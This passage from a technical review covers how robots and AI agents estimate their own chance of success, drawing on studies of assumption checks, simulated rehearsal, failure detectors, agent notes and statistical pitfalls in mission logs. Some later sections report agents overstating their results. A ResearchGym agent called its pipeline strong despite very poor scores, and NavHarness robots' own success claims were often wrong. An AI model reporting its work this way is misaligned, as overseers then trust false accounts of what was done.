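Missions in which assumptions were violated more often tended to take longer. In the four navigation mazes, the rate of detected violations correlated with completion time at 0.778, 0.874, 0.802 and 0.890, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The simulator stopped any run that reached 400 seconds, so the full times of the slowest runs are unknown.

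In all three studies, missions that later failed received much lower estimates, on average, than missions that later succeeded. For the navigation robot and the arm, this gap appeared at the start. In the navigation task, every group of assumption checks that the researchers tried distinguished well between failures and successes by a tenth of the way through the allowed time. Progress checks alone did much worse early in these two tasks, since a robot that has barely moved has made little progress to measure.

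In the Markov-chain maze, good discrimination came later than it did for the other two robots, but still by halfway. Cao and colleagues explain that overhead cameras showed the other two robots their whole workspace at once, while this robot could sense only the squares next to it, so it had to encounter more of the maze before it could detect that its model was wrong. The inspection drone is probably between these cases, because it can test its sensors and motors on the ground but will not encounter the gusts around the mast until it gets there.

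These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly similar to the training. The navigation robot faced new mazes with the same kinds of fault in the same ranges, and the arm faced new block layouts with the same kind of camera trouble. The Markov-chain study went further by testing combinations of errors, although the robot had already encountered similar errors one at a time.

### When conditions changed during a mission

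Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through six runs and compared estimates from the assumption checks alone, the progress checks alone and both together. The runs give examples of how each estimate can fail, but six runs are too few to measure how often.

In one navigation run, the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds, at a level included in the training runs. The assumption checks reacted immediately, and the estimate based on them fell. The progress-only estimate stayed high for much longer because the robot had done well until then. In another run, they removed the noise after 60 seconds, and the progress-only estimate was just as slow to recover.

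Wheel damage caused a more serious error. After 60 seconds of normal operation, the researchers set the wheel bias to −4.5, outside the range of −2 to 2 covered by the training runs. The robot then drove in circles whenever it tried to go straight. Its checks detected that its assumptions no longer held, but it still predicted that it would finish on time, and the estimate began to fall only after a long delay.

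The nearest past moments came from robots with milder wheel trouble, and many of those robots had presumably arrived. The checks in this task also gave only yes-or-no answers, so slight drift and driving in circles could look alike. More detailed checks would help tell them apart, but nearest-neighbour prediction still could not predict a relative delay worse than any in the logs, because no neighbour can have a larger scale factor than the largest one recorded.

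The final probability also hides how far away the neighbours are. In the navigation task, a neighbour's weight before normalization is

max(0, 5 − distance) + 0.5.

If all 15 neighbours are at a distance of 5 or more, each gets the same weight, which is one-fifteenth after normalization. The software then reports a probability just as it would if it had found 15 close matches. Cao and colleagues suggest that AAT should also check whether its past missions cover the current conditions, which is a separate problem from predicting the outcome.

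In one run with the arm, a person spent the first 60 seconds moving each block away as the arm reached for it. The training runs contained nothing like this, and the check meant to detect moving objects did not work properly. The assumption checks therefore missed the problem, and the estimate based on them mistakenly predicted success. The progress checks detected the repeated failed attempts, and after 30 to 40 seconds the estimates that used them gave a high probability of failure.

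The person then stopped interfering, and the arm finished within the next 100 seconds. The assumption-only estimate was therefore right about the outcome, but only because the person stopped. Scoring the estimates on this outcome alone would have made the checks that missed the problem look better than those that detected it.

In the Markov-chain maze, the researchers added walls after step 15. One check detected them a step later, and the assumption-only estimate fell but soon recovered because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From about step 29 the robot kept hitting walls, but the designers had written no assumption check for collisions, and the assumption-only estimate did not respond until step 36. The progress checks counted collisions, so their estimate dropped sharply once the collisions began. The combined estimate responded to both the new walls and the collisions,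 and was the best of the three in this run.

### What the checks cost

The navigation robot's mapper, planner and controller took about 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment took over 2,700. Lines of code are a rough measure of effort, but the researchers also found the assessment harder to build than the behaviour it assessed. A team with a fixed budget might have used that time to make the robot fail less often.

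Israelsen and colleagues raise the related objection that a sophisticated machine in a complex setting relies on so many assumptions that designers can hardly list them all, let alone check them. Cao and colleagues accept that a complete list may be impossible. They propose using progress checks to catch what the list misses, and reusing checks between robots. Many robots share the same navigation and motion-planning libraries, whose developers could publish the assumptions along with the code.

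A smaller set of checks may also be enough. In the navigation task, the five sensor checks alone discriminated well after only 5% of the allowed time, but the experiment favoured them because the researchers had altered the camera in every combination of faults. For a drone whose main trouble is wind, checks on drift and motor load would probably matter more. Some overlap between checks is useful. In one run with the arm, a slight change in the lighting set off two checks, but others showed that the camera could still see every block. The estimate stayed high, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

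*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) proposes also using the self-assessment from these checks to explain a robot's behaviour to people. An operator would learn more from "drift has exceeded 1 m" than from a success probability of 40%.

### Scarce failures and poor calibration

AAT needs examples of missions that went wrong, and operators cannot deliberately damage an expensive drone to get them. In *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (2023), Cao, Crandall and colleagues therefore trained software only on normal runs and had it flag moments that looked different. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four such detectors scored 0.96 to 0.97 for the navigation robot and 0.89 to 0.93 for the arm.

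An unusual mission may still succeed, however. The navigation robot took 96 seconds on average in normal conditions and 105 seconds when its speed was wrong. With a noisy camera it took 254 seconds, and with both a noisy camera and drifting wheels it took 300. A detector trained on normal runs can flag all of these faults, but it cannot tell the harmless one from the serious ones. The researchers found early signs that a single recorded example of each fault might be enough to identify which one is occurring. The operator could then look up how much delay that fault had caused before.

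AAT's probabilities were also less accurate than its good discrimination suggested. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (2023), Cao, Crandall and Goodrich found that the probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the navigation task and 24.4 points for the arm. If AAT gives the arm an 80% chance of success, the arm could easily succeed only 56% of the time.

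A second model estimates whether AAT's prediction of success or failure is correct, using the average distance to the neighbours, AAT's own probability, the share of the predicted time that has passed and the share of the task completed. Its calibration errors were 0.7 and 2.6 points. A much simpler correction, which fits a curve from predicted probabilities to actual results, did about as well, with errors of 0.7 and 1.8 points.

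The second model can identify which predictions to distrust. For the arm, it scored 0.948 at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. The original AAT model scored 0.774 at separating successes from failures, and the simple correction left that score unchanged. The two scores measure different abilities, although the researchers present the higher one as an improvement. An operator could use the corrected AAT model to estimate the probability of success and the second model to warn when that estimate is unreliable. The second model also restores the information about distance that AAT loses when it normalizes the weights.

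### Maps of past failures

A robot that works in one building can judge similarity more simply, by whether it has been in the same place before. Engineers represent the building as a graph of locations joined by routes. The robot counts how often it fails on each route, and its planner weighs the risk of failure against the length of the journey.

Suppose a corridor takes 5 minutes, but the robot gets stuck there on 20% of trips and a rescue takes 20 minutes. The corridor's expected time is 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 minutes. A 7-minute detour where the robot gets stuck on 1% of trips has an expected time of 7.2 minutes, so the planner chooses the detour.

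The robot has to get stuck several times to learn that the corridor is risky, and it must start again in each new building. Gurău and colleagues used more than counts. They combined camera images with the robot's location to predict where its vision would fail, based on earlier failures in the same environment, and had the robot switch between levels of autonomy. The robot learns more from each failure this way, but it still needs to have visited the place before.

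Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, tried to predict failures in places a robot had never visited. Their wheeled robot measured distances with a pair of cameras, a method that can fail on blank walls and shiny surfaces. The system, called CPIP, learns in two stages from logs of earlier missions:

1. It compares the distances from the paired cameras with those from a separate depth camera. Where they disagree, it labels that part of the image as a source of error. A neural network learns to recognize such parts in new images.
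2. It finds the suspicious parts of images recorded shortly before a person had to intervene. Another model learns which of them lead to failures, and whether the failure is one the robot can recover from with help.

The two stages make good use of scarce failure data. The depth camera labels many images without human help, so the first network has plenty of examples. The second model only has to learn which vision errors matter for driving. To test this design, Rabiee and colleagues trained a single network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as CPIP in the environment where both were trained, but much worse in a new one.

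Each time the robot travels a route, CPIP updates its belief that the route will cause a failure. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure, the rule is

new odds = odds from the latest image × old odds / starting odds.

Suppose the starting probability of failure is 10% and the network estimates 70% from the latest image, so the belief becomes 70%. If the robot passes again and the network again estimates 70%, the belief rises to 98%. The formula treats the two images as independent evidence, but both may show the same glass door, and if the network misjudged it once, it will probably do so again. The formula also treats a human intervention as an observation, so the robot can learn from failures it did not predict.

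Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each route. They tested both in environments where neither had been before.

| Test | Tasks | CPIP: tasks completed | Counting: tasks completed | CPIP: failures avoided | Counting: failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Real robot, whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
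| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

The real-robot tests were small. If the planners were equally good and the tasks independent, all three incomplete tasks in the maze would be the counting planner's about 11% of the time by chance. The simulation is stronger evidence. There, CPIP failed to avoid 3 failures, compared with 17 for the counting planner. In the maze, CPIP's completed tasks took 4% longer than those of a planner that knew the true failure probabilities, while the counting planner's took 22% longer.

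CPIP still had to recognize the cause of a failure from its training logs. In the simulation it correctly predicted just over 70% of failures of each type, and most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in the logs. It also predicts only failures with a visible cause. A similar system on the inspection drone might learn to avoid glare from a metal roof, but camera images would give it little warning of a gust.

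### Developments up to 2026

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, generalized the first stage of CPIP. With their method, a robot learns to predict whether a perception error will occur and how large it is likely to be by checking its sensors against one another and training on the disagreements. They applied it to distance measurement and to software that tracks a robot's position while building a map. Because the robot labels its own logs, its error estimates can keep improving after deployment.

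CPIP planned only on a coarse map, and its developers named close-range planning as a next step. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a close-range planner that considers many short paths, rejects those near parts of the image that its vision software is likely to misread, and chooses the best of the rest. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up and turns away.

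*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes software that sorts logged failures into types without a predefined list. The software sorted a robot's collisions in simulated offices into groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. Several of the groups matched causes that people had already identified by hand. Such groups could help an operator apply lessons from one building to another, since many buildings share hazards such as glass doors.

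Simply adding failures to the training data may not help, though. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that failure data did not improve performance when the learning method used it without structure. A more structured method worked better, and the controller it trained on a wheeled robot also guided a four-legged robot around obstacles without collisions.

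Several 2026 systems store experience that a robot can consult while it plans. *Robo-Cortex* (2026) describes a robot that learns rules of thumb in simulation. The system's basic version reached only 4 of 10 goals in a real living room and supermarket, often because the robot lost sight of a landmark and kept going without detecting the error. In one reported case, the learned rules enabled the robot to detect this error and return to the last place where it had been on course. This shows that rules learned in simulation can work on a real robot, but one case is too few to estimate how often they do.

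*NavHarness* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a map, markers for places and a list of completed tasks as it works in the same simulated house over several days. Without the map and markers, it needed 32% more steps and kept returning to places it had already visited. Without the task list, it needed 25% more steps, even though it still had the map, because it repeated goals it had already reached.

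These results measure how much memory improves navigation, but an operator deciding whether to send the robot also needs to know how likely it is to succeed. An engineer could estimate that probability for each stored route from *NavHarness*'s task records, much as earlier planners counted failures in a corridor. Someone would first have to check the recorded outcomes, because the records include the agent's own account of each task.

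## Learned models that predict a robot's own performance

Nearest-neighbour prediction can't forecast a relative delay worse than any in the logs, but a learned model of how the robot behaves can, because it calculates what would happen next instead of looking up past outcomes. If the inspection drone has never flown in a 13 m/s wind with a worn battery, a model of how wind and battery charge affect its motion can still predict that flight's delay, although the prediction isn't guaranteed to be right.

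### Rehearsing the mission in simulation

Conlon and colleagues gave a simulated drone a *world model*, a neural network that takes the drone's current state and a control action and predicts its state one second later. The state consists of 18 numbers, including position, tilt, speed, wind, battery charge and payload. They trained the network on recordings of 40,000 one-minute simulated flights in which the drone made random control movements. The drone also uses the model to fly. Every second, its planner tests many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, and the drone carries out only the first action in that sequence.

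Before a mission, the software grades many simulated flights with *generalized outcome assessment* (GOA), an extension of the outcome assessment in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The original graded them in reward points, so users had to understand the reward function before they could set a standard. GOA instead ranks outcomes that matter to an operator, such as the number of targets visited, from worst to best. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable outcome, *m*, and the software calculates

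*U* = sum of (*z* − *m* + 1) × *P*(*z*) over all outcomes at or above *m*,

*L* = sum of (*m* − *z*) × *P*(*z*) over all outcomes below *m*,

GOA = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

*P*(*z*) is the share of simulated flights that ended with outcome *z*. The score runs from −1 to 1. Operators would see a label instead of the number: "very good" above 0.5, "fair" from −0.2 to 0.2 and "very bad" below −0.5.

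Suppose the inspection drone must photograph all four sides of a mast and does so in six of ten simulated flights.

| The other four flights | *U* | *L* | GOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph three sides | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Photograph no sides | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.45 |

The chance of success is 60% in both rows, but the second score is much lower because the failures are worse. GOA is therefore not a probability, and engineers can't test its calibration by counting successes. If the only outcomes are success and failure, GOA equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of successes. It would help operators to ask for *p* as well as the score.

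In the experiment, a small fixed-wing drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it could. The software simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7 m/s.

| Outcome | Calm: average (standard deviation) | Windy: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

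Confidence in visiting at least three targets fell from "very good" in calm air to "fair" in the wind, and confidence in finishing with at least 40% of the battery fell from "very good" to "very bad". The average time to the first target barely changed, so the average alone would not have shown the risk of a late arrival. The spread doubled because the wind sometimes carried the drone towards a target and sometimes delayed it until the last few seconds.

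These results show that the score changes sensibly when the mission gets harder, but the researchers didn't check whether it matches real flights. The simulated flights ran in the simulator that had supplied the training data, and the learned model only chose the actions. If an error in the learned model made the drone fly badly, the bad flying would appear in the simulation and lower the score. An operator without a trusted simulator would have to simulate the flights with the learned model itself, and the model's errors would then carry over into the score.

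Running more simulated flights would not correct errors in the model. If all 25 simulated flights succeed, the failure rate in simulation could still be as high as 11%, and running 10,000 flights would remove almost all of that uncertainty. But if the model underestimates how far a gust pushes the drone, 10,000 flights would give a very precise but wrong estimate of the real failure rate. The planner can make the error worse because it picks the actions that look best in the model, including some that look good only because the model is wrong.

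The inspection drone also has much less data to learn from. Its first 200 flights, at 20 minutes each, total 4,000 minutes, a tenth of what Conlon and colleagues used. The drone flew in strong wind for only 200 of its 4,000 minutes.

### Reassessing during the flight

The 2023 algorithm by Conlon and colleagues repeats the whole assessment only after a surprising observation, because repeating it every second would take too much computing. It measures surprise with the *surprise index*, the total probability of all outcomes that were less likely under the model than the observed one.

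Suppose the model gave the inspection drone a 50% chance of no drift at a certain moment, 30% of a 1 m drift, 16% of 2 m and 4% of 3 m. If the drone has drifted 1 m, the index is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If it has drifted 2 m, the index is 0.04. The software calculates an index for each quantity it monitors and takes the lowest. With a threshold of 0.05, a 2 m drift would trigger new simulated flights from the drone's current position.

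The 2023 study tested this with a simulated robot that chose among three delivery points on a map of craters and dust, with 100 attempts in each condition. Reassessment made no difference when the map stayed accurate, but when the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot made significantly more deliveries with reassessment than with a single assessment at the start.

A 2024 follow-up, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, switched to a wheeled robot, tested in simulation and in a laboratory. The model's predictions matched the robot's observations less well when the researchers put sandbags or a cardboard box in the robot's path without adding them to the model. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, and each reassessment took about 46 seconds. Raising the threshold made the robot reassess more often, which reduced the error in its confidence but took more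 time.

The researchers measured that error against the same assessment run continuously, not against whether the robot reached its goal. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy the robot loses by assessing itself less often, but not whether the continuous assessment was right.

The 46-second delay would matter far more in the air, because a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, while a wheeled robot can stop and wait. On flight 201, only two seconds separated the failed drift check from the near miss, so a new estimate would have arrived long after the pilot took over. For a danger that close, the drone needs a simple rule, such as backing away at once, and can reassess the rest of the mission afterwards.

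Reassessment also works only if the robot corrects its model first. In the laboratory, the robot identified obstacles by their printed markers and added the obstacles to its model before simulating again. The drone can't identify gusts this way. If it simulates the rest of its flight with the same mistaken response to wind, the new forecast will start from the right position but repeat the old error.

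### Detecting that a learned policy is about to fail

Many newer robots have no explicit model in which to simulate a task beforehand. They use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "fold the towel". For these robots, researchers have built detectors that monitor the policy as it runs and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail.

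*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from successful and failed runs. It converts the VLA's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it chooses a movement, into a single failure score. Signs of success and failure in the activations are similar across tasks, so the detector can work on tasks that were absent from its training data. It outperformed the other detectors tested on such tasks. The researchers set its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past runs to hold a chosen error rate, such as 5% false alarms. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past ones.

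Examples of failure are often scarce, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need any. Many VLAs plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan has the arm moving left at a given moment and the next has it moving right, the policy is probably failing. This test would miss a robot that reaches steadily for the wrong object. The method also includes a second detector, which catches other kinds of failure.

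Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, built the failure signal into the policy itself. Their policy starts from random movements and improves them in several steps, each of which should raise a learned score called energy. Training on expert demonstrations determines how much energy the movements should still have to gain at each stage. The failure signal is the average gap between that expected gain and the actual one:

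*U* = average over all steps of | energy still to gain / *D* − expected gain |,

where *D* is the squared distance between the first and final versions of the movements. The robot raises an alarm when *U* stays above a threshold for several plans in a row.

They tested the signal on simulated tabletop tasks, both in their original form and with seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or different lighting. They used a tenth of the runs to set the threshold, aiming for about 10% false alarms, and tested on the rest. The older detector in the table, Diff-DAgger, uses the policy's training error as its signal. A discrimination score of 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

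| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 61.3% | 10.2% | 0.843 |
| Diff-DAgger's signal on the EqC policy | 72.8% | 8.8% | 0.889 |
| EqC | 77.9% | 8.5% | 0.924 |

Such an alarm is more useful when the robot fails more often. On the inspection drone, a detector with EqC's error rates would catch one or both of the two failures in the 190 light-wind flights, but it would also raise about 16 false alarms, so a pilot would soon learn to ignore it. In the ten strong-wind flights, it would catch about three of the four failures and probably raise at most one false alarm.

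Pooling the original and altered tasks may also overstate how well the detectors work. The EqC policy succeeded on 94% of the original tasks but only 39% when the robot started in a different position. A signal that only detected the unusual start would therefore rank many failures correctly without distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. A smaller test by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem. It used 50 recorded attempts by a real robot to stack blocks, half of them failures. The EqC signal separated successes from failures early, while the Diff-DAgger signal mostly overlapped between the two groups. These results don't show how EqC would perform on an entirely new task.

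The alarms can also help a robot improve. In further tests, an expert took over at each alarm, and the researchers retrained the policy on the expert's recoveries. After 30 recoveries, success at block stacking rose from 0% to 96.7%. It reached only 58.3% when a skilled operator, rather than the alarm, determined when to step in. In a separate garment-folding test, an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra replaced the expert. Retraining on six of its recoveries raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 100% over 20 trials. Each retraining produces a new policy, however, so engineers would have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates again.

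All of these detectors need a policy that is already running, so they can warn a pilot during a flight but can't help an operator decide whether the drone should take off.

### Robots that keep written records

A robot controlled by a large language model can use written notes about itself, its past tasks or both.

*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci et al., 2026) describes a text file about the robot. Software generates the file from the robot's design files and running programs, and it lists the robot's joints, sensors, software functions and unknowns. The unknowns are the most useful part for self-assessment. For one gripper, the file records that a successful command proves only that the fingers reached their position. It lists whether the robot is still holding the object as unknown, because the robot has no sensor for that. Before the robot acts, a language model compares the request with the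 file and can report that the robot lacks a necessary function.

In the experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program for a simulated one-armed robot to pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the file, the agent finished in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, the agent failed all 19 of its attempts before its 110 minutes ran out. Each condition had only one run, so luck could explain part of the difference. The experiment measured how quickly the agent built a working program, but didn't test how often it would refuse a task that the robot couldn't do.

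*NavHarness* adds a record of past tasks, and its evidence is much stronger because its benchmark contains 2,669 search tasks in 36 simulated houses. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in control, the robot completed 81.5% of tasks, compared with 66.8% when it lost its maps and notes after each one. The content of the notes also mattered. When the robot restarted a failed search, a structured note listed the places it had searched, the places it had evidence to rule out and the options it hadn't tried. Replacing that note with an ordinary summary of the same length lowered success to 73.2%. A note from a different task lowered it to 68.5%, below the 71.1% achieved without restarting.

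Its developers also measured how often the recorded task outcomes were correct. Accepting the robot's own claims gave 82.6% accuracy, hardly better than labelling every task a success. Accuracy rose to 90.7% when a separate language model judged each outcome from camera views and other records, without seeing the robot's claim. The developers warn that a false success can spread into the robot's long-term notes, and that correcting one copy doesn't correct the others. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot agents that save skills in a library, similarly found that wrong beliefs carry over to later tasks as readily as useful skills. The library helped most when the agent already succeeded some of the time, since a weak agent saved little of value and a strong one had little room to improve.

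Notes of this kind don't yet contain a probability. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations*, with two robot arms that build Lego models. They divide each job into skills, such as picking up a brick or handing it to the other arm, and define what must be true before and after each one. The system logs every use of a skill, which yields a failure probability for each step from one skill to the next. The planner could then avoid a worn brick that often slips, or add a camera check before a risky step, though so far people make these adjustments by hand.

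Breaking a mission into steps helps when there are few missions to learn from, because one 36-brick model provides 36 examples of placing a brick. But a small error in the estimated failure rate per brick becomes a large error in the prediction for the whole model. If each brick has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the arms finish the model 70% of the time. At 2%, they finish it 48% of the time. An engineer who counted one failure in 100 bricks could easily estimate 1% when the true rate is 2%.

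Yu and colleagues used the logs mainly to design new camera checks. Before the changes, the arms completed 3 of 14 attempts at four different models, and afterwards they completed 4 of 4. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. The improved system could also pause and ask a person to correct the model, so a person may have helped with some of the four.

### Can language-model agents forecast their own success?

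An agent that can read its own records might estimate its chance of success when asked. Researchers have tested such forecasts mostly on programming and text-based tasks, and the agents are usually too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Forecasts made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agent had less information at that point, but the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

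*ResearchGym* (2026) gives an example of this optimism persisting during a task. An agent trying to improve a training method wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. It made its optimistic statements after changing the code or launching new jobs, without having run a test to support them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut examined whether experience helps. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, they told the model whether it had succeeded, and they kept all earlier results in its context.

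Every model remained overconfident after nine contracts, but several of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could solve.

In a test on longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on a set of software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. These exact results may not hold for current systems, because newer models have replaced all of those tested and, in an earlier experiment, overconfidence fell from weaker to stronger Claude models.

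Training on outcomes works better than showing a model a few results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara trained a small language model to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. After each attempt, the training rewarded each statement by

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, an honest forecast earns the most. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.60.

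The average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 6%, like the drone that reports 97% for every mission, would have done even better on this measure. Discrimination between successful and failed attempts in the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

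Hathidara then separated two abilities that this score combines. The agent became better at recognizing which tasks it tends to fail, even at the first step. When it tried the same task several times, it was no better than before at telling the successful attempts from the failed ones. In a second set of text-based tasks, it did get better at telling them apart early in each attempt, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. An inspection drone trained this way might learn to give strong-wind flights a low probability of success without learning which of those flights will fail.

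That would still be useful to an operator, although a count of past missions could provide much of the same information. If an agent succeeded on 22% of its logged missions, engineers can correct a forecast of 77% without retraining the agent. The agent's forecast is worth adding only if it ranks missions better than a ranking based on the logged conditions.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Simulated rehearsal | Failure detector | Written records |
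|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many recordings of how the machine moves, including in harsh conditions | Labelled runs or expert demonstrations | A few tasks, with independently checked outcomes |
| Computation | About 47 seconds per assessment for Conlon and colleagues' drone | Little more than the policy itself | Many calls to a large language model |
| When it gives an estimate | Before and during a mission | During a mission | Before and during a mission |
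| In unfamiliar conditions | Extrapolates, perhaps badly | May raise an alarm, with unknown error rates | May expose a gap in the notes, but the agent tends to be overconfident |

Rehearsal in simulation is the best of these methods for deciding whether the inspection drone should take off on its next strong-wind flight. Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to build a simulator without relying on data from the ten past flights, which they can use to check it. During the flight, a failure detector could warn the pilot, provided that it responds within a second or two. Written records are useful for facts that a wind model would miss, such as a cracked propeller guard that a technician found last week.

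Each method can also produce an estimate for a storm with 25 m/s winds that the drone has never encountered, so the software must separately test whether the conditions are unfamiliar.

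## How a narrow set of past missions misleads

An estimate can also be badly wrong even when the next mission looks familiar and every log is accurate. Such errors have several causes, some of which affected Waymo's driverless taxis even after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

### A different mix of conditions

When the inspection drone moves to the coast, where half of its flights are in strong wind, its expected success rate falls from 97% to

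0.5 × 98.9% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%.

The operator can notice this change without waiting for failures by tracking wind conditions on each flight. Only 5% of the logged flights were in strong wind. If that rate still held, the chance of four or more strong-wind flights in the next ten would be about 0.1%. Failures are a slower sign, because the drone would have a 32% chance of completing its first five coastal flights without one.

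To correct for this, the drone can estimate its success rate in each condition separately and weight the results by the new mix, as the formula does. But the estimate then depends heavily on the condition with the fewest flights. The drone's true success rate in strong wind could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so its overall rate at the coast could be from 63% to 93%. The correction is also valid only if strong wind at the coast is like strong wind inland, which may be false if coastal gusts are sharper.

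### Missions that nobody flew

Operators tend to accept missions they expect to succeed. Suppose the drone's operator received 30 requests to fly in strong wind and accepted most of those with moderate gusts but few with heavy gusts.

| Gusts | Requests | Flown | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Heavy | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The logs show six successes in ten flights. To estimate the success rate for all 30 requests, engineers can weight each group's success rate by its number of requests: (10 × 75% + 20 × 0%) / 30 = 25%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. The operator accepted one in ten heavy-gust requests, so each heavy-gust flight counts as ten.

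The weights also magnify the effect of chance. If one of the two heavy-gust flights had succeeded and one more of the moderate-gust flights had failed, the logs would still show six successes in ten, but the corrected estimate would be 54%. The method fails if the operator accepted no heavy-gust requests, because there are no heavy-gust flights to weight. It also fails if the operator relied on something nobody recorded, such as the look of the sky. A large difference in acceptance rates between conditions and a drop in the success rate when a less selective operator takes over are both warning signs.

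The drone's software can create the same gap by turning down missions itself. Suppose it declines any mission with an estimated success rate below 70%, and its true rate in strong wind is 80%. It has a 12% chance of succeeding on six or fewer of its first ten strong-wind flights. If that happens, it stops flying in strong wind, so its estimate stays too low indefinitely.

An estimate that is too high tends to correct itself, because the drone keeps flying and later failures bring the estimate down. For example, a drone with a true success rate of 60% has a 38% chance of succeeding on at least seven of its first ten flights, which would make its early estimate too high. If the estimate is so low that the drone refuses to fly in strong wind, the operator can detect the problem because refusals accumulate while the number of strong-wind logs stops growing. Occasional trial missions can correct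 the estimate, at some risk to the drone.

Restrictions on real fleets have the same side effect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from times and places with a higher risk of such floods. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

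The restriction reduced the danger immediately. But if the fleet then has no flood incidents, this only shows that the cars have avoided floods. Waymo's engineers would need other evidence, such as test-track results, to show that the cars now stop for floodwater.

### Missions that left no log

Missions that end badly are the most likely to leave no log, as when Autosub2 disappeared under the ice. If the drone had made three more strong-wind flights that ended in loss and left no log, its success rate in strong wind would be 6 of 13, or 46%, instead of the 60% calculated from its logs.

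The operator can find such gaps by comparing the number of logs with an independent count, such as take-offs or battery charges. The software can also open a record before each take-off and treat the flight as a failure until someone establishes what happened. This may underestimate the success rate, which could be as high as 9 of 13, or 69%, if the three drones landed safely and only their memory cards failed. Until someone finds out, the operator should use the whole range from 46% to 69%.

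Outside observers can help fill gaps in a system's record of its past missions. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars without having to rely on Waymo's own monitoring.

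Outside records can be incomplete too, especially in an emergency. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency believes the records greatly understate the disruption to public transport, because its staff put running the service ahead of paperwork.

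### Many failures from one cause

Suppose a company has 100 drones and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more drones fail on any given day is about 1 in 13 million. But if every failure comes from a storm that disables all 100 drones at once, each drone still fails on 1% of days, and the chance of losing ten or more on any given day is 1 in 100.

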